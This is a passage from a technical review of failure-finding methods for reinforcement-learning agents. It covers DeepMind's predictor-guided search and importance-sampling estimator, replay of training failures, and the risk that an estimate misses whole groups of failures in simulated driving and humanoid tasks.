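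A predictor that still scores poses by the old falls ranks every backward lean above every pair of crossed legs. If the evaluator draws 1,000 poses at random and tests the one with the highest score, it almost always tests a backward lean, from which the agent no longer falls. Only about one draw in 23,000 contains no backward lean. On average, this evaluator needs more than three million episodes to find a fall, while random testing needs 100,000.

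Including training progress as an input offers some protection. The predictor can learn that a pose is no longer dangerous from recent successes alone, and successes are plentiful. In the last 20,000 episodes, the nearly finished agent would start from about 200 backward leans without falling, which should lower their scores. Crossed legs might then rank highest, if the network retains what it learned from the two early falls.

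The protection fails when the finished agent has a weakness that earlier versions lacked. Late in training, the humanoid might replace a slow shuffle with a quick recovery step that works better from nearly every pose but trips it when its legs are crossed. The earlier, shuffling agents never tripped this way, so the log contains hardly any examples. Reliability can also drop during training. Across the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, it rose and fell several times.

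Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is insufficient if the agent under test fails in completely different ways from the weaker agents, but they point out that it worked well on the car and the humanoid. *CoachNet* (2021) uses the same kind of training data for a predictor that also forecasts the agent's next states. It also warns that the approach could become ineffective if the failures of different versions of the agent are uncorrelated.

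### How many old failures survive

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* independently tested the method on three agents, one that parks a car, one that drives along a road and one that walks as a humanoid. Its version of the DeepMind approach trained a classifier on each agent's log, generated many random situations and tested the agent in the one the classifier scored highest. In 100 tests, this found an average of 13 failures in parking and 5 in driving, while random testing found about one in each.

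For the humanoid, both methods found about one failure, although the paper reports a statistically significant difference in all three tasks. Yet the humanoid classifier had looked by far the best on held-out training episodes. Its predictions of a fall were right 62% of the time, while the parking and driving classifiers' predictions of failure were right about a quarter of the time. The held-out episodes covered nearly all of training, including a period when the humanoid fell often, so a predictor can do well on them and still be of little help in finding the finished agent's failures.

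In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption more directly on the same three kinds of task by putting the final agent back into situations from the training log. The percentages below follow from the counts and failure rates they report.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Final agent fails where the logged episode failed | 40% | 41% | 62% |
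| Final agent fails where the logged episode succeeded | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of the final agent's failures that were successes in the log | 30% | 57% | 44% |

The final humanoid and driving agents are each about ten times as likely to fail in a situation where a weaker version failed as in one where it succeeded, and the final parking agent is about 90 times as likely. This supports the assumption, but most of the final humanoid agent's falls came from poses that an earlier version had survived. Some of this is chance, because a pose that causes a fall half the time will often give different results on two runs of the same agent, and Xu and colleagues ran each situation only once.

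The continuation approach doesn't need the very same poses to remain dangerous, only similar ones, so a better test is whether a predictor trained on old outcomes can rank new ones. Xu and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when failures rank above successes. Random ranking scores about the failure rate itself. On held-out humanoid poses, a plain classifier scored 2.2 times the random level against the logged outcomes and 2.3 times against the final agent's outcomes. For driving, the figures were 1.9 and 1.8. The classifier was therefore about as good at ranking the final agent's failures as the old ones, though not very good at either. (In parking it appeared to do better on the final agent, but that result depends on about a dozen failures in each test set.)

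Such a classifier seems to be weak largely because it learns only from each episode's starting situation and whether the agent failed, and ignores the rest of the log. Xu and colleagues used the same weaker agents to train a *world model*, which learns from every step of the logged episodes and then simulates how a new episode would unfold. When tested against the final agent's outcomes, the world model scored 0.42 in driving and 0.20 on the humanoid, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the classifier.

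These agents fail in 1% to 13% of episodes. Xu and colleagues' humanoid falls about 7,000 times as often as DeepMind's, so their results don't show whether old failures remain informative when an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes. DeepMind's own search is still the main evidence for agents that fail that rarely.

### Relaxing the assumption

Near misses in a training log can help find failures even when most of the recorded failures no longer recur. In another experiment, *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* used easier training environments, without parked cars or with gentler bends, so that the finished agents would handle most of the situations in which they had failed during training. Rerunning those situations produced about one failure per 100 tests in parking, one for the humanoid and two in driving. The researchers then trained a predictor on how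 close each logged episode had come to failure, for example how far the car had strayed from the middle of the road. A search guided by this predictor found 3, 12 and 10 failures per 100 tests, respectively.

An evaluator can also vary the tests in case the predictor gives high scores to only one kind of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) still uses a predictor trained on the log, but searches for situations that are varied as well as high-scoring. In the humanoid example, this would mean testing some crossed legs even when the predictor gave higher scores to backward leans.

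Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, let the adversary learn how far to trust its experience with earlier systems. Their adversary doesn't choose a starting situation. It intervenes at every step, for example by changing how a pedestrian moves in front of a car, and learns the value of each possible intervention in each state s. For a new system it combines its old value estimates $Q_1, \dots, Q_k$ with a new one, $Q_{\text{base}}$, learned from scratch:

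$$\hat{Q}(s) = w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,Q_i(s).$$

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the state, so the adversary can rely on an old estimate in some states and ignore it in others. This is meant to prevent *negative transfer*, where old knowledge makes performance worse, as with the backward leans. In the experiments, simply continuing to train an old adversary on the new system often gave a worse final result than starting from scratch.

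The continuation approach suits one series of Corso and Kochenderfer's driving tests, in which a car's blind spot shrinks from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions, because the later failures lie largely within the earlier ones. It is less suited to the other series, in which nine cars have narrow blind spots pointing in different directions, because a pedestrian who is invisible to one car may be in plain view of the next. For these cars, they add a learned transformation to each old estimate, which can in effect turn the old blind spot to face the new direction. They report that this can help even when the systems fail in substantially different ways.

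The adversary still has to make the new system fail fairly often to learn the weights, the transformations and $Q_{\text{base}}$. It can do this because it controls the pedestrian at every step. An evaluator who can only choose the humanoid's starting pose, and whose old failures no longer apply, must again run about 110,000 episodes for each new example.

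## Finding the first failure

With a trained failure predictor, an evaluator can search for a failure in a short loop. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* it has three steps:

1. Draw n initial conditions at random from the test distribution $P_X$.
2. Compute the score f(x) of each one, and run the agent once from the initial condition with the highest score.
3. Stop if the agent fails. Otherwise draw n new initial conditions and repeat.

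Each round scores n candidates and runs the agent for one episode, however large n is. Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 tracks for the car and n = 10,000 poses for the humanoid, so a 33-round humanoid search scores 330,000 poses but runs the agent only 33 times.

### Why each round starts from new draws

If the predictor f equalled the true failure chance $f_*$ everywhere, the evaluator would not need the new draws. It could find the most dangerous initial condition and keep running the agent from there until it fails. If the agent fails there 20% of the time, this takes five runs on average. No other plan can do better, because no other initial condition has a higher chance of failure.

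If the predictor is imperfect, an evaluator who keeps repeating one top-scoring pose may never see a fall. Suppose the agent falls 20% of the time from half of the top-scoring poses and never falls from the other half. The evaluator then has a 50% chance of having picked a harmless pose. Drawing a new top-scoring pose each round gives every run a 10% chance of a fall, so the search takes ten runs on average. That is twice as many as with a perfect predictor, but the search can't get stuck on a harmless pose.

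*The Pursuit of Diversity* reports that searching for tests that were varied as well as high-scoring reduced the time needed to find a failure by up to 67%, compared with searching for high scores alone.

The larger n is, the more the search relies on the predictor. At n = 1, the search is random testing. At a very large n, it would keep choosing the same few top-scoring conditions and would get stuck almost as easily as a search that repeats a single pose. Uesato and colleagues did not tune n, because an evaluator with a limited budget who wants a single failure couldn't tune it either. They later tried values ten times smaller and ten times larger to see how much the choice had mattered.

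The selected condition's chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the chances of all n candidates, which averages np, where p is the agent's failure probability. The search therefore needs at least 1/(np) episodes on average, and never fewer than one. The last column of the table gives this minimum for an agent with the median failure rate.

| Agent | n | Median episodes to a failure (range over five agents) | Fewest possible |
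|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | 23 (4–61) | 10 |
| Car | 1,000 | 5 (3–11) | 1 |
| Car | 10,000 | 3 (2–6) | 1 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 (57–220) | 110 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 (19–56) | 11 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 (7–25) | 1.1 |

Reducing n tenfold made the median search four to five times as long. For the humanoid, most of that increase was unavoidable because most rounds of only 1,000 poses contain no dangerous pose. The search took 173 episodes, not far above the lower limit of 110.

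Increasing n tenfold shortened the search for every agent, by a median factor of 1.7 for the car and 2.4 for the humanoid. But at n = 100,000, the humanoid search took ten times as many episodes as the limit, so errors in the predictor's ranking matter much more at that size. The search still showed no sign of getting stuck on harmless poses.

### Episodes saved

The main experiment compared the search with random testing and with replay, which reruns the agent from initial conditions that caused failures during training. The table gives the median number of episodes to a failure, with the minimum and maximum over five agents in brackets.

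| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | no failure found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Reduction compared with random testing | 198-fold (65–250) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |

Uesato and colleagues calculated these average search lengths from failure rates. They ran each agent five million times from random initial conditions and 20,000 times from selected ones, then divided the number of runs by the number of failures. A single search can be much longer or shorter than average. When the average is 33 episodes, half of all searches end within 23, and about one in twenty takes more than 97.

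The random-testing figure for the median humanoid agent is based on only about 45 falls, so it has an uncertainty of roughly 15%, which is negligible compared with a 3,100-fold difference. The researchers tested the saved version of each humanoid agent that they had estimated to be the most reliable, because they wanted to know whether the search works when failures are very rare.

The rarity of failures also helps explain why the search gained more on the humanoid than on the car. If an agent crashes once in 1,000 random episodes, the search can't achieve more than a 1,000-fold saving, even if it finds a crash on its first run. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* independently tested agents that failed in about one random test in 100, so the largest possible gain was about 100-fold. DeepMind's much larger figures therefore don't show that its predictors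 were better.

### Hours saved

For the humanoid, the gain is smaller in hours than in episodes. Random testing took 77 hours to find one fall, while the search took six minutes. But the evaluator must first train the predictor, which took 70 minutes. Including that time, the comparison is 77 hours against 76 minutes, a 61-fold gain. (An appendix puts the humanoid predictor's training at 50 minutes, which would raise the gain to about 83-fold.)

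Training time accounts for most of the gap between 3,100 and 61. Each round also took longer than an episode of random testing, at about 11 seconds (six minutes for 33 rounds) compared with about 2.5 seconds. Drawing and scoring 10,000 poses presumably accounts for the extra time.

The predictor only has to be trained once, so how much the training time matters depends on how rare the failures are and how many the evaluator wants to find. In 76 minutes, random testing runs about 1,800 humanoid episodes. If the agent fell once in 1,000 episodes, random testing would usually find a fall before the predictor was ready. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, finding each further fall takes six minutes with the predictor and 77 hours without it.

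The 77 hours also seem to assume a single processor, because in another experiment Uesato and colleagues ran eight million humanoid episodes in 231 processor-days, which again comes to 2.5 seconds each. They had trained the agent on 32 processors. Random testing on all 32 would find a fall in about two and a half hours on average, about twice as long as training the predictor and searching with it. The predictor still saves a great deal of computation, but it would save little time for someone with a cluster who wants one fall. A physical robot can't be copied onto 32 processors, so for robots the number of episodes is the better measure.

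### Replaying old failures

Replay is the simpler alternative because it needs the training log but no predictor. Uesato and colleagues first replayed failures from the copy of the agent with the least exploration noise, starting with the most recent, and then those from noisier copies. Replaying the most recent failures first, regardless of noise, worked slightly worse.

For the median humanoid agent, replay needed about 10,000 episodes to find the first failure. Random testing needed 11 times as many, and the search with the predictor needed 300 times fewer. At 2.5 seconds per episode, replay takes about seven hours, so the search with the predictor is only five or six times faster once the predictor's training time is included.

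The more serious drawback is that replay can miss failures for ever. The log contains a finite number of old failures, and an agent may have learned to handle all of them while still failing from other initial conditions. A predictor can give a high score to a pose that resembles an old failure but never occurred in training. According to the workshop version, replay found no failure in one of the five humanoid runs or in any of the driving runs. (Its table still gives 220,000 episodes as the maximum for the humanoid, which is hard to reconcile with a run in which replay never succeeded.)

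The driving result is weak evidence against replay in general. The car had trained on sharper turns than those in the test, and by the end of training it could handle the tracks where it had crashed earlier. The comparison might have been closer with a car trained on ordinary tracks.

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, replaying old failures worked better than DeepMind's search. Replay found 31 failures per 100 tests in parking and 13 in driving, compared with 13 and 5 for DeepMind's search. But it was hardly better than random testing for agents that no longer failed in most of the old cases. An evaluator can check whether replay works for a given agent by replaying a few hundred of its old failures before training a predictor. On the humanoid, this replay would take less than half an hour.

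A search can also start from recorded failures. The same researchers used a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters candidate situations and keeps those with the highest predicted danger. When it started from recorded failures, its best version for each task found 27 failures per 100 tests in parking and 42 in driving, compared with 8 and 6 for the best versions that started from random situations.

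Some of those failures may have already been in the log. Xu and colleagues checked for this in their own driving tests, where a similar search using their world model produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs. Of these, 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. A copy is good evidence that the finished agent still fails, but it doesn't help a developer find failures that aren't already in the log.

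### How far the comparison reaches

The advantage over random testing is too large to be measurement noise, but five agents per task are too few to establish how much it varies between agents. A sixth agent from the same training process would have a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five on any given measure. Both tasks also ran in simulators, where 12 numbers or a single pose could describe the initial conditions. An evaluator testing a car in traffic would have to choose among far more varied situations, and the predictor would need to learn from them.

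The episode counts exclude the training episodes that produced the log. This is fair for a developer, who has the log anyway. An outside auditor who receives only the finished agent would have to repeat the training, which for the humanoid would take about 275,000 episodes, more than twice as many as random testing needs on average to find a fall. The method therefore helps the auditor find the first failure in fewer episodes only if the developer also provides the log or some weaker versions of the agent.

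Uesato and colleagues compared their search only with random testing and replay, not with the cross-entropy method or subset simulation, two established ways of steering tests towards rare failures. The experiment shows that a predictor trained on weaker agents greatly improves on random testing, but not that it is the best way to do so.

### What a failure proves

Any failure the search finds is a real failure in the simulator. The predictor only selects what to test, so its mistakes can waste episodes but can't produce a false positive. The initial condition comes from the test distribution, so the agent could have encountered it in ordinary testing.

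An agent may fail because the situation is impossible. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* checked for this by resuming each agent's training on the failures that every method had found. After some extra training, the agents learned to handle all of them, so the failures reflected weaknesses in the agents. If an agent kept failing after such retraining, the cause could be either the situation or the learning method.

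The search deliberately picks dangerous poses, so a fall after 33 selected runs doesn't mean that the agent falls once in 33 random episodes. It does imply a minimum failure rate, because the selected poses can fail at most n times as often as random ones. If they fail once in 33 runs on average with n = 10,000, the agent must fail at least once in 330,000 random episodes on average. The measured rate for the median agent was once in 110,000, only about three times this minimum. A single fall gives a much less certain minimum, because it may have come unusually early.

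An unsuccessful search does not set an upper limit on the agent's overall failure rate. If 1,000 selected poses produce no fall, the rule of three puts the failure rate among poses selected this way below about 0.3%. The agent may still fail often from poses that the predictor scores low.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. Several of their pairings of a predictor with a search method found no failure in 50 runs, although searches with the world model found one in a median of 1.5 to 12.5 runs, depending on the task and the search method. In the parking task, one pairing found no new failure in any of ten attempts of 50 runs each. Random testing, at its average rate on that task, would have found about five.

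## Estimating how often the agent fails

If an evaluator runs the agent mostly from dangerous initial conditions, the raw failure rate will overstate the failure probability p. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result. If the evaluator samples a condition twice as often as it occurs in the test distribution, each result from it counts half. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities back to work on nuclear shielding in 1950. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, notes that it can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

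### Counting failures with weights

Suppose that two groups of initial conditions, K and H, each make up 0.1% of the test distribution $P_X$. The agent fails in 1% of its runs from either group and never fails from anywhere else. Its failure probability is then

$$p = 0.001 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.01 = 2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or one failure in 50,000 episodes. With 10,000 random runs, an evaluator has an 82% chance of seeing no failure at all.

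An evaluator who knows about both groups can take half of the runs from K and half from H. Each group then appears 500 times as often as normal, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures with a total weight of 0.2, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct failure rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

In general, the evaluator draws initial conditions from a *proposal distribution* with density q instead of the test distribution with density $p_X$, and computes

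$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\,C_t, \qquad W_t = \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)},$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if run t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals p. A condition x appears with density q(x), fails with probability $f_*(x)$ and carries the weight $p_X(x)/q(x)$, so q cancels and leaves the average of $f_*$ over the test distribution. The only requirement is that q is above zero wherever the agent can fail. A bad choice of q therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make single estimates very unreliable.

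### DeepMind's estimator

Uesato and colleagues use their failure predictor f to build the proposal distribution. The procedure needs no list of dangerous groups, only a score for each draw:

1. Draw an initial condition x from $P_X$, and accept it with probability $f(x)^{1/2}$. If it fails this lottery, draw another.
2. Run the agent once from the accepted condition. If it fails, add $1/f(x)^{1/2}$ to a running total S.
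3. Repeat until the agent has completed T runs.
4. Draw a much larger number of fresh conditions and average $f(x)^{1/2}$ over them, without running the agent. Call this average Z.
5. Report ZS/T.

The constant Z is needed because the lottery rejects most draws and the running total doesn't reflect how many. With a perfect predictor, f is 0.01 in K and H and zero elsewhere. The procedure accepts one in ten draws from either group and none from elsewhere, so Z is 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs the agent fails about 100 times, and each failure adds 10 to the total, making it about 1,000. The estimate is then 0.0002 × 1,000 / 10,000, which is again $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

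In this example, the evaluator has to draw and score about 5,000 conditions for each run, which is practical only because both steps take much less computation than running the agent.

### Why the square root

The sampler accepts draws in proportion to the square root of f, rather than f itself, because an initial condition determines only the probability of failure, and the outcome still depends partly on chance.

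Because the estimate is unbiased, the best proposal distribution is the one with the smallest variance. For a single run, the variance of the weighted outcome WC is the average of $W^2C^2$ minus $p^2$. Since C is either 0 or 1, $C^2$ equals C, and the average of C at x is $f_*(x)$. The variance is therefore

$$\int \frac{p_X(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \;-\; p^2.$$

Only the integral depends on q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products, gives it a lower limit,

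$$\int \frac{p_X(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \;\ge\; \left(\int p_X(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}\,dx\right)^2,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when q(x) is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$.

K and H are equally dangerous, so they don't show how the rules differ. Suppose instead that H fails in 0.01% of its runs while K still fails in 1%, and that the evaluator knows both rates.

| Rule for dividing the runs between K and H | Share of runs from K | Variance per run |
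|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| In proportion to √f | 91% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| In proportion to f | 99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Equal division uses half the runs on a group where the agent hardly ever fails. Division in proportion to f tests H so rarely that each failure there carries about 100 times the weight of a failure in K, so one lucky or unlucky run in H changes the estimate a lot. The two rules perform equally well when every group has the same size, and division in proportion to the square root of f does better than both.

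If K and H are again equally dangerous, the perfect predictor gives a variance of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ per run, 500 times lower than random testing's variance of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The standard error with the predictor is 10% of p after 10,000 runs, while random testing needs five million runs to reach the same precision.

If the initial condition alone decided the outcome, $f_*(x)$ would be 0 or 1 everywhere and taking the square root would change nothing. The best proposal distribution would produce only conditions that always fail. Every run would fail and have the same weight, p, so the variance would be zero and a single run would give the exact answer. When chance also affects the outcome, even a perfect predictor leaves some variance, because 99 of every 100 runs from K succeed.

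(A perfect predictor would actually make all these runs unnecessary, since its average score over the test distribution is p. The runs are there to correct a predictor that is wrong.)

Uesato and colleagues prove the square-root rule for outcomes of 0 or 1, and describe the best rule for other random outcomes as an open question. Chen and Choe had already answered it in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017). If V is any numerical outcome, such as the damage from a crash, the best density is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{E[V^2 \mid x]}$, which becomes the DeepMind rule when V is 0 or 1. Chen and Choe applied their result to wind turbine reliability, using some of their simulation runs in a first round to estimate $E[V^2 \mid x]$. DeepMind's method replaces that first round with the predictor trained on weaker agents.

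### When the predictor misses a group

Now suppose the predictor scores K correctly but has learned nothing about H, and gives H the same score as every harmless condition, f = 10⁻⁶. The table below shows what happens in 10,000 runs.

| | Share of test distribution | Runs | Expected failures | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.1% | 910 | 9.1 | 0.011 |
| H | 0.1% | 9 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
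| All other conditions | 99.8% | 9,081 | 0 | – |

H produces no failure in about 91% of such tests. The estimate then comes entirely from K and is near $10^{-5}$, half the true value. In most of the remaining tests H fails once, which adds $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and raises the estimate to about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, six times the true value. The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, making the average exactly $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

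The usual error bar is also wrong. A typical test contains nine failures from K, which gives a 95% range of roughly $0.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and the true value lies outside that range. Running more tests at first makes the problem worse. A test of 100,000 runs still has a 40% chance of containing no failure from H, in which case the estimate is near $10^{-5}$ and its error bar is three times narrower.

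DeepMind's estimator has one setting, α, meant for errors in the predictor. The evaluator can accept draws with probability $f^\alpha$ instead of $f^{1/2}$. An α of zero gives random testing, and a larger α concentrates the runs on high scores. Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger α if the predictor overestimates the risk and a smaller one if it underestimates it. This advice can't refer to an error that multiplies every score by the same factor, since the normalizing constant Z would cancel it. α changes how much the differences between scores affect which draws are accepted.

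A smaller α doesn't help in the example. With α = 1/4, the test still includes about ten runs from H, as many as random testing would, while the runs from K drop from 910 to 99. No α can make the test favor H over harmless conditions with the same score. A smaller α is useful when the predictor rates a dangerous group below everything else. If H had a score of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, the test would include it about once in 110,000 runs with the square root and about once in 10,000 with α = 1/4.

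### What the experiments found

Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as a success if it was between p/3 and 3p. They repeated each test many times to find how many episodes were needed for 95% of the estimates to succeed.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimator with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | about 15-fold | 34-fold |

For the humanoid, the estimator needs about 5% as many episodes as training did, while random testing needs nearly twice as many.

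A simple calculation confirms the figure of 510,000. If the agent falls once in 110,000 episodes, it will fall about 4.6 times on average in 510,000. There is a 5.5% chance of seeing fewer than two falls, which would give an estimate below a third of the true rate. More than 13 falls, which would make the estimate too high, almost never happen. Random testing therefore estimates the rate to within a factor of three about 94.5% of the time, which agrees with 95% given the rounding.

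The same calculation shows that the size of the gain depends on the required success rate. With just under 330,000 random episodes, one fall is enough for a success and the chance of error is about 5.4%, but the chance of error jumps to 20% just above 330,000, where one fall is no longer enough. Uesato and colleagues mention that their curves have such bumps. If they had required 94% success instead of 95%, random testing would have passed at about 330,000 episodes, and the gain would have been nearer 22-fold. For the car, 11,000 random episodes is more than the median agent would need, but it fits an agent that crashes roughly once in 2,000 episodes, a rate within the range of the five agents.

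Both gains are far below the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in the search for a first failure. A search can succeed while missing whole groups of failures, but an estimate has to include them. In the example, a search that scores 1,000 draws per round would find a failure in K after about 160 runs on average, 300 times faster than random testing, even though the predictor gives no information about H. The smaller gains may mean that DeepMind's predictors ranked some failures poorly, although the square root also spreads the runs more widely than a search does.

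### Do the results show good coverage?

*Coverage* is the degree to which a test samples every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator has good coverage because it "samples from all possible failures". They reason that if it had tested some failures far too rarely, the large weights would have made its variance extremely high.

In the example, the flawed predictor raises the true variance per run, taken over all possible tests, from $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly 300 times as much. But H fails in only 9% of tests of 10,000 episodes. An evaluator who runs one such test will usually see no failure from H and measure a variance of about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, a hundred times too small.

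DeepMind's check was stronger than this, because the researchers compared their estimates with the true failure rates. They measured those rates separately by running 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, with an uncertainty of 5% for driving and 20% for the humanoid. If the estimator had usually missed most of the failures, its estimates would have been noticeably lower than the measured rates.

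However, with an allowance of a factor of three, an estimate can leave out half of the failure probability, or even 60%, and still be above p/3. With 50,000 runs, the flawed predictor in the example passes the test about 98% of the time, yet in 63% of those tests H never fails and the estimate misses half the risk. Random testing would need about 237,000 runs to pass 95% of the time. By DeepMind's measure, this estimator would appear nearly five times as efficient as random testing, with good coverage.

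The humanoid and driving results support a weaker conclusion, that the estimator usually sampled the kinds of failure that make up at least a third of the total. Uesato and colleagues also repeated the comparison with narrower and wider allowances, and their estimator still did much better than random testing. A narrow allowance tests coverage better, because the estimator can fail by missing a smaller group of failures.

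An evaluator with a new agent can't repeat this check, because it requires a reliable value of p, and anyone who could run 20 million random episodes to get one wouldn't need the estimator. Good coverage on five humanoids is some evidence that the estimator would work on a sixth from the same training process, but very little evidence that it would work on a different kind of agent.

### DeepMind's replies

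Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of some conditions, the estimate will often be too low when the number of runs is limited. They mainly reply that random testing on a practical budget would probably find no failures, so any adversary is a large improvement. This is largely right in the example, since an estimate of half the true value is more useful than the zero that random testing usually gives. But an evaluator who sees no failure in 10,000 random runs can at least report, by the rule of three, that p is probably below 0.03%. That loose bound is correct, whereas the narrow error bar from the flawed predictor excludes the true value.

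They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents typically overestimates the risk. But only the ratios between scores matter, so overestimation helps only if it raises the scores of neglected conditions more than the others. The humanoid's predictor does this for unfamiliar poses, so if H consisted of such poses, the estimator would test it often. The car's predictor does not. Both predictors could still give low scores to a group of conditions that weaker agents handled well, even if the final agent fails on them.

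Another suggestion is to run random testing in parallel and use its estimate if it finds several failures. The evaluator then needs at most twice as many episodes as with random testing alone, but may still miss failures. In the example, 10,000 parallel random runs would find 0.2 failures on average, so the evaluator would almost always fall back on the flawed estimate. Finding five failures would take about 250,000 random runs. The rule also introduces a small upward bias, because it switches to random testing when random testing has found many failures.

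For stronger guarantees, Uesato and colleagues refer to *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (2014), which divides the runs between several unbiased estimators as results come in, to minimise the squared error of the combined estimate. This method presumably has to judge the estimators by their results so far, so one that has not yet sampled a failure in H would seem more accurate than it is.

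Hesterberg had proposed a simpler combination, the *defensive mixture*. The evaluator draws a fixed share λ of the runs from the test distribution and the rest from the proposal distribution, then weights all of them as a single sample. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of random testing. He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. When λ is one half, this takes as many runs as using both methods in parallel, but it keeps all of the results instead of discarding half.

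The mixture is useful when the predictor gives a dangerous group a lower score than everything else. If H had a score of 10⁻¹⁰, a single failure from it in 10,000 runs would add 0.011 to the estimate, which is 550 times the true failure probability. With half of the runs drawn at random, such a failure could add at most 0.0002. In the original example, where H has the same score as the harmless conditions, the mixture changes almost nothing because H already receives about as many runs as it would under random testing.

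### Looking for signs of a missed group

Later researchers have shown that this kind of underestimate is a general problem and that the usual warning signs can fail. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a case with two failure regions. The initial condition is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the number is far above or far below zero. The evaluator knows only about the upper region and shifts all the sampling there. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, while the measured error stays small.

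The missing part can be much larger than half. If the system fails above 3 or below −2.4, its failure probability is about 0.95%. Sampling from a normal distribution centred on 3 would give an estimate of about 0.13%, one seventh of the true value, because only about three in 100 million runs would land in the lower region.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, had already shown that the measured variance is a flawed test of whether an estimate has converged. They prove that, for any tolerance, an estimate will probably pass the test within a number of runs that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. That number can be impractically large, so the proof matters mainly in principle. But they give a small simulation in which the estimated error stayed low up to a million samples although the actual error did not.

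Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, the average ratio of the largest weight to the sum of all weights. If this ratio is below about 1%, the sample is probably large enough. An evaluator using DeepMind's method could compute it without running the agent, because the weights depend only on the predictor's scores. In the example, however, the largest weight is 0.011% of the total, so the estimator passes easily despite being flawed. The weights show that the runs cover the test distribution, but they contain no information about where the failures are. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their check can fail, and give a case where half of the target distribution is concentrated at a single point that the sampling almost never reaches.

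*Effective sample size*, another common check, converts a set of unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted runs. For the flawed predictor it is about 9,100 out of 10,000, which looks excellent. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use it to detect weights that are becoming unstable while they build a proposal distribution. They judge their finished estimates against independently estimated probabilities, which, like DeepMind's comparison, works only where the answer is already known. They report the 95th percentile of the error across repeated estimates rather than the average, because a limited number of repeats can miss the rare, large errors that dominate an average.

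Experiments in engineering show how large the errors can be. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) tests methods that fit a smooth statistical surface to a few simulator results and use it to choose the next ones. When the surface gave a probability for at least one kind of failure that was wrong by more than a factor of two, the median estimate was 67% of the true value and the worst was 6%. Otherwise, the median was 99%. Every error this large in the study was an underestimate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three failure regions, and methods that adjust their sampling as they go can easily miss the third. According to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), sampling methods based on learned optimisation also tend to converge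 on a few kinds of failure.

This work has not yet produced a reliable diagnostic. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a case where the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low. It calls this error arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right, but still calls for methods to detect it. Five years later, *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* suggests checking where the selected tests fell or drawing independent validation samples, but does not validate either method.

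Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier to mark a region certain to contain every failure, then measure the probability of that region. A poor classifier makes the region too large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds. This guarantee rests on the assumption that, roughly, any condition more extreme in every respect than a failing one must also fail. That may be reasonable for the load on a bridge, but it is hard to defend for a humanoid's starting pose, where bending a knee further can make a fall less likely.

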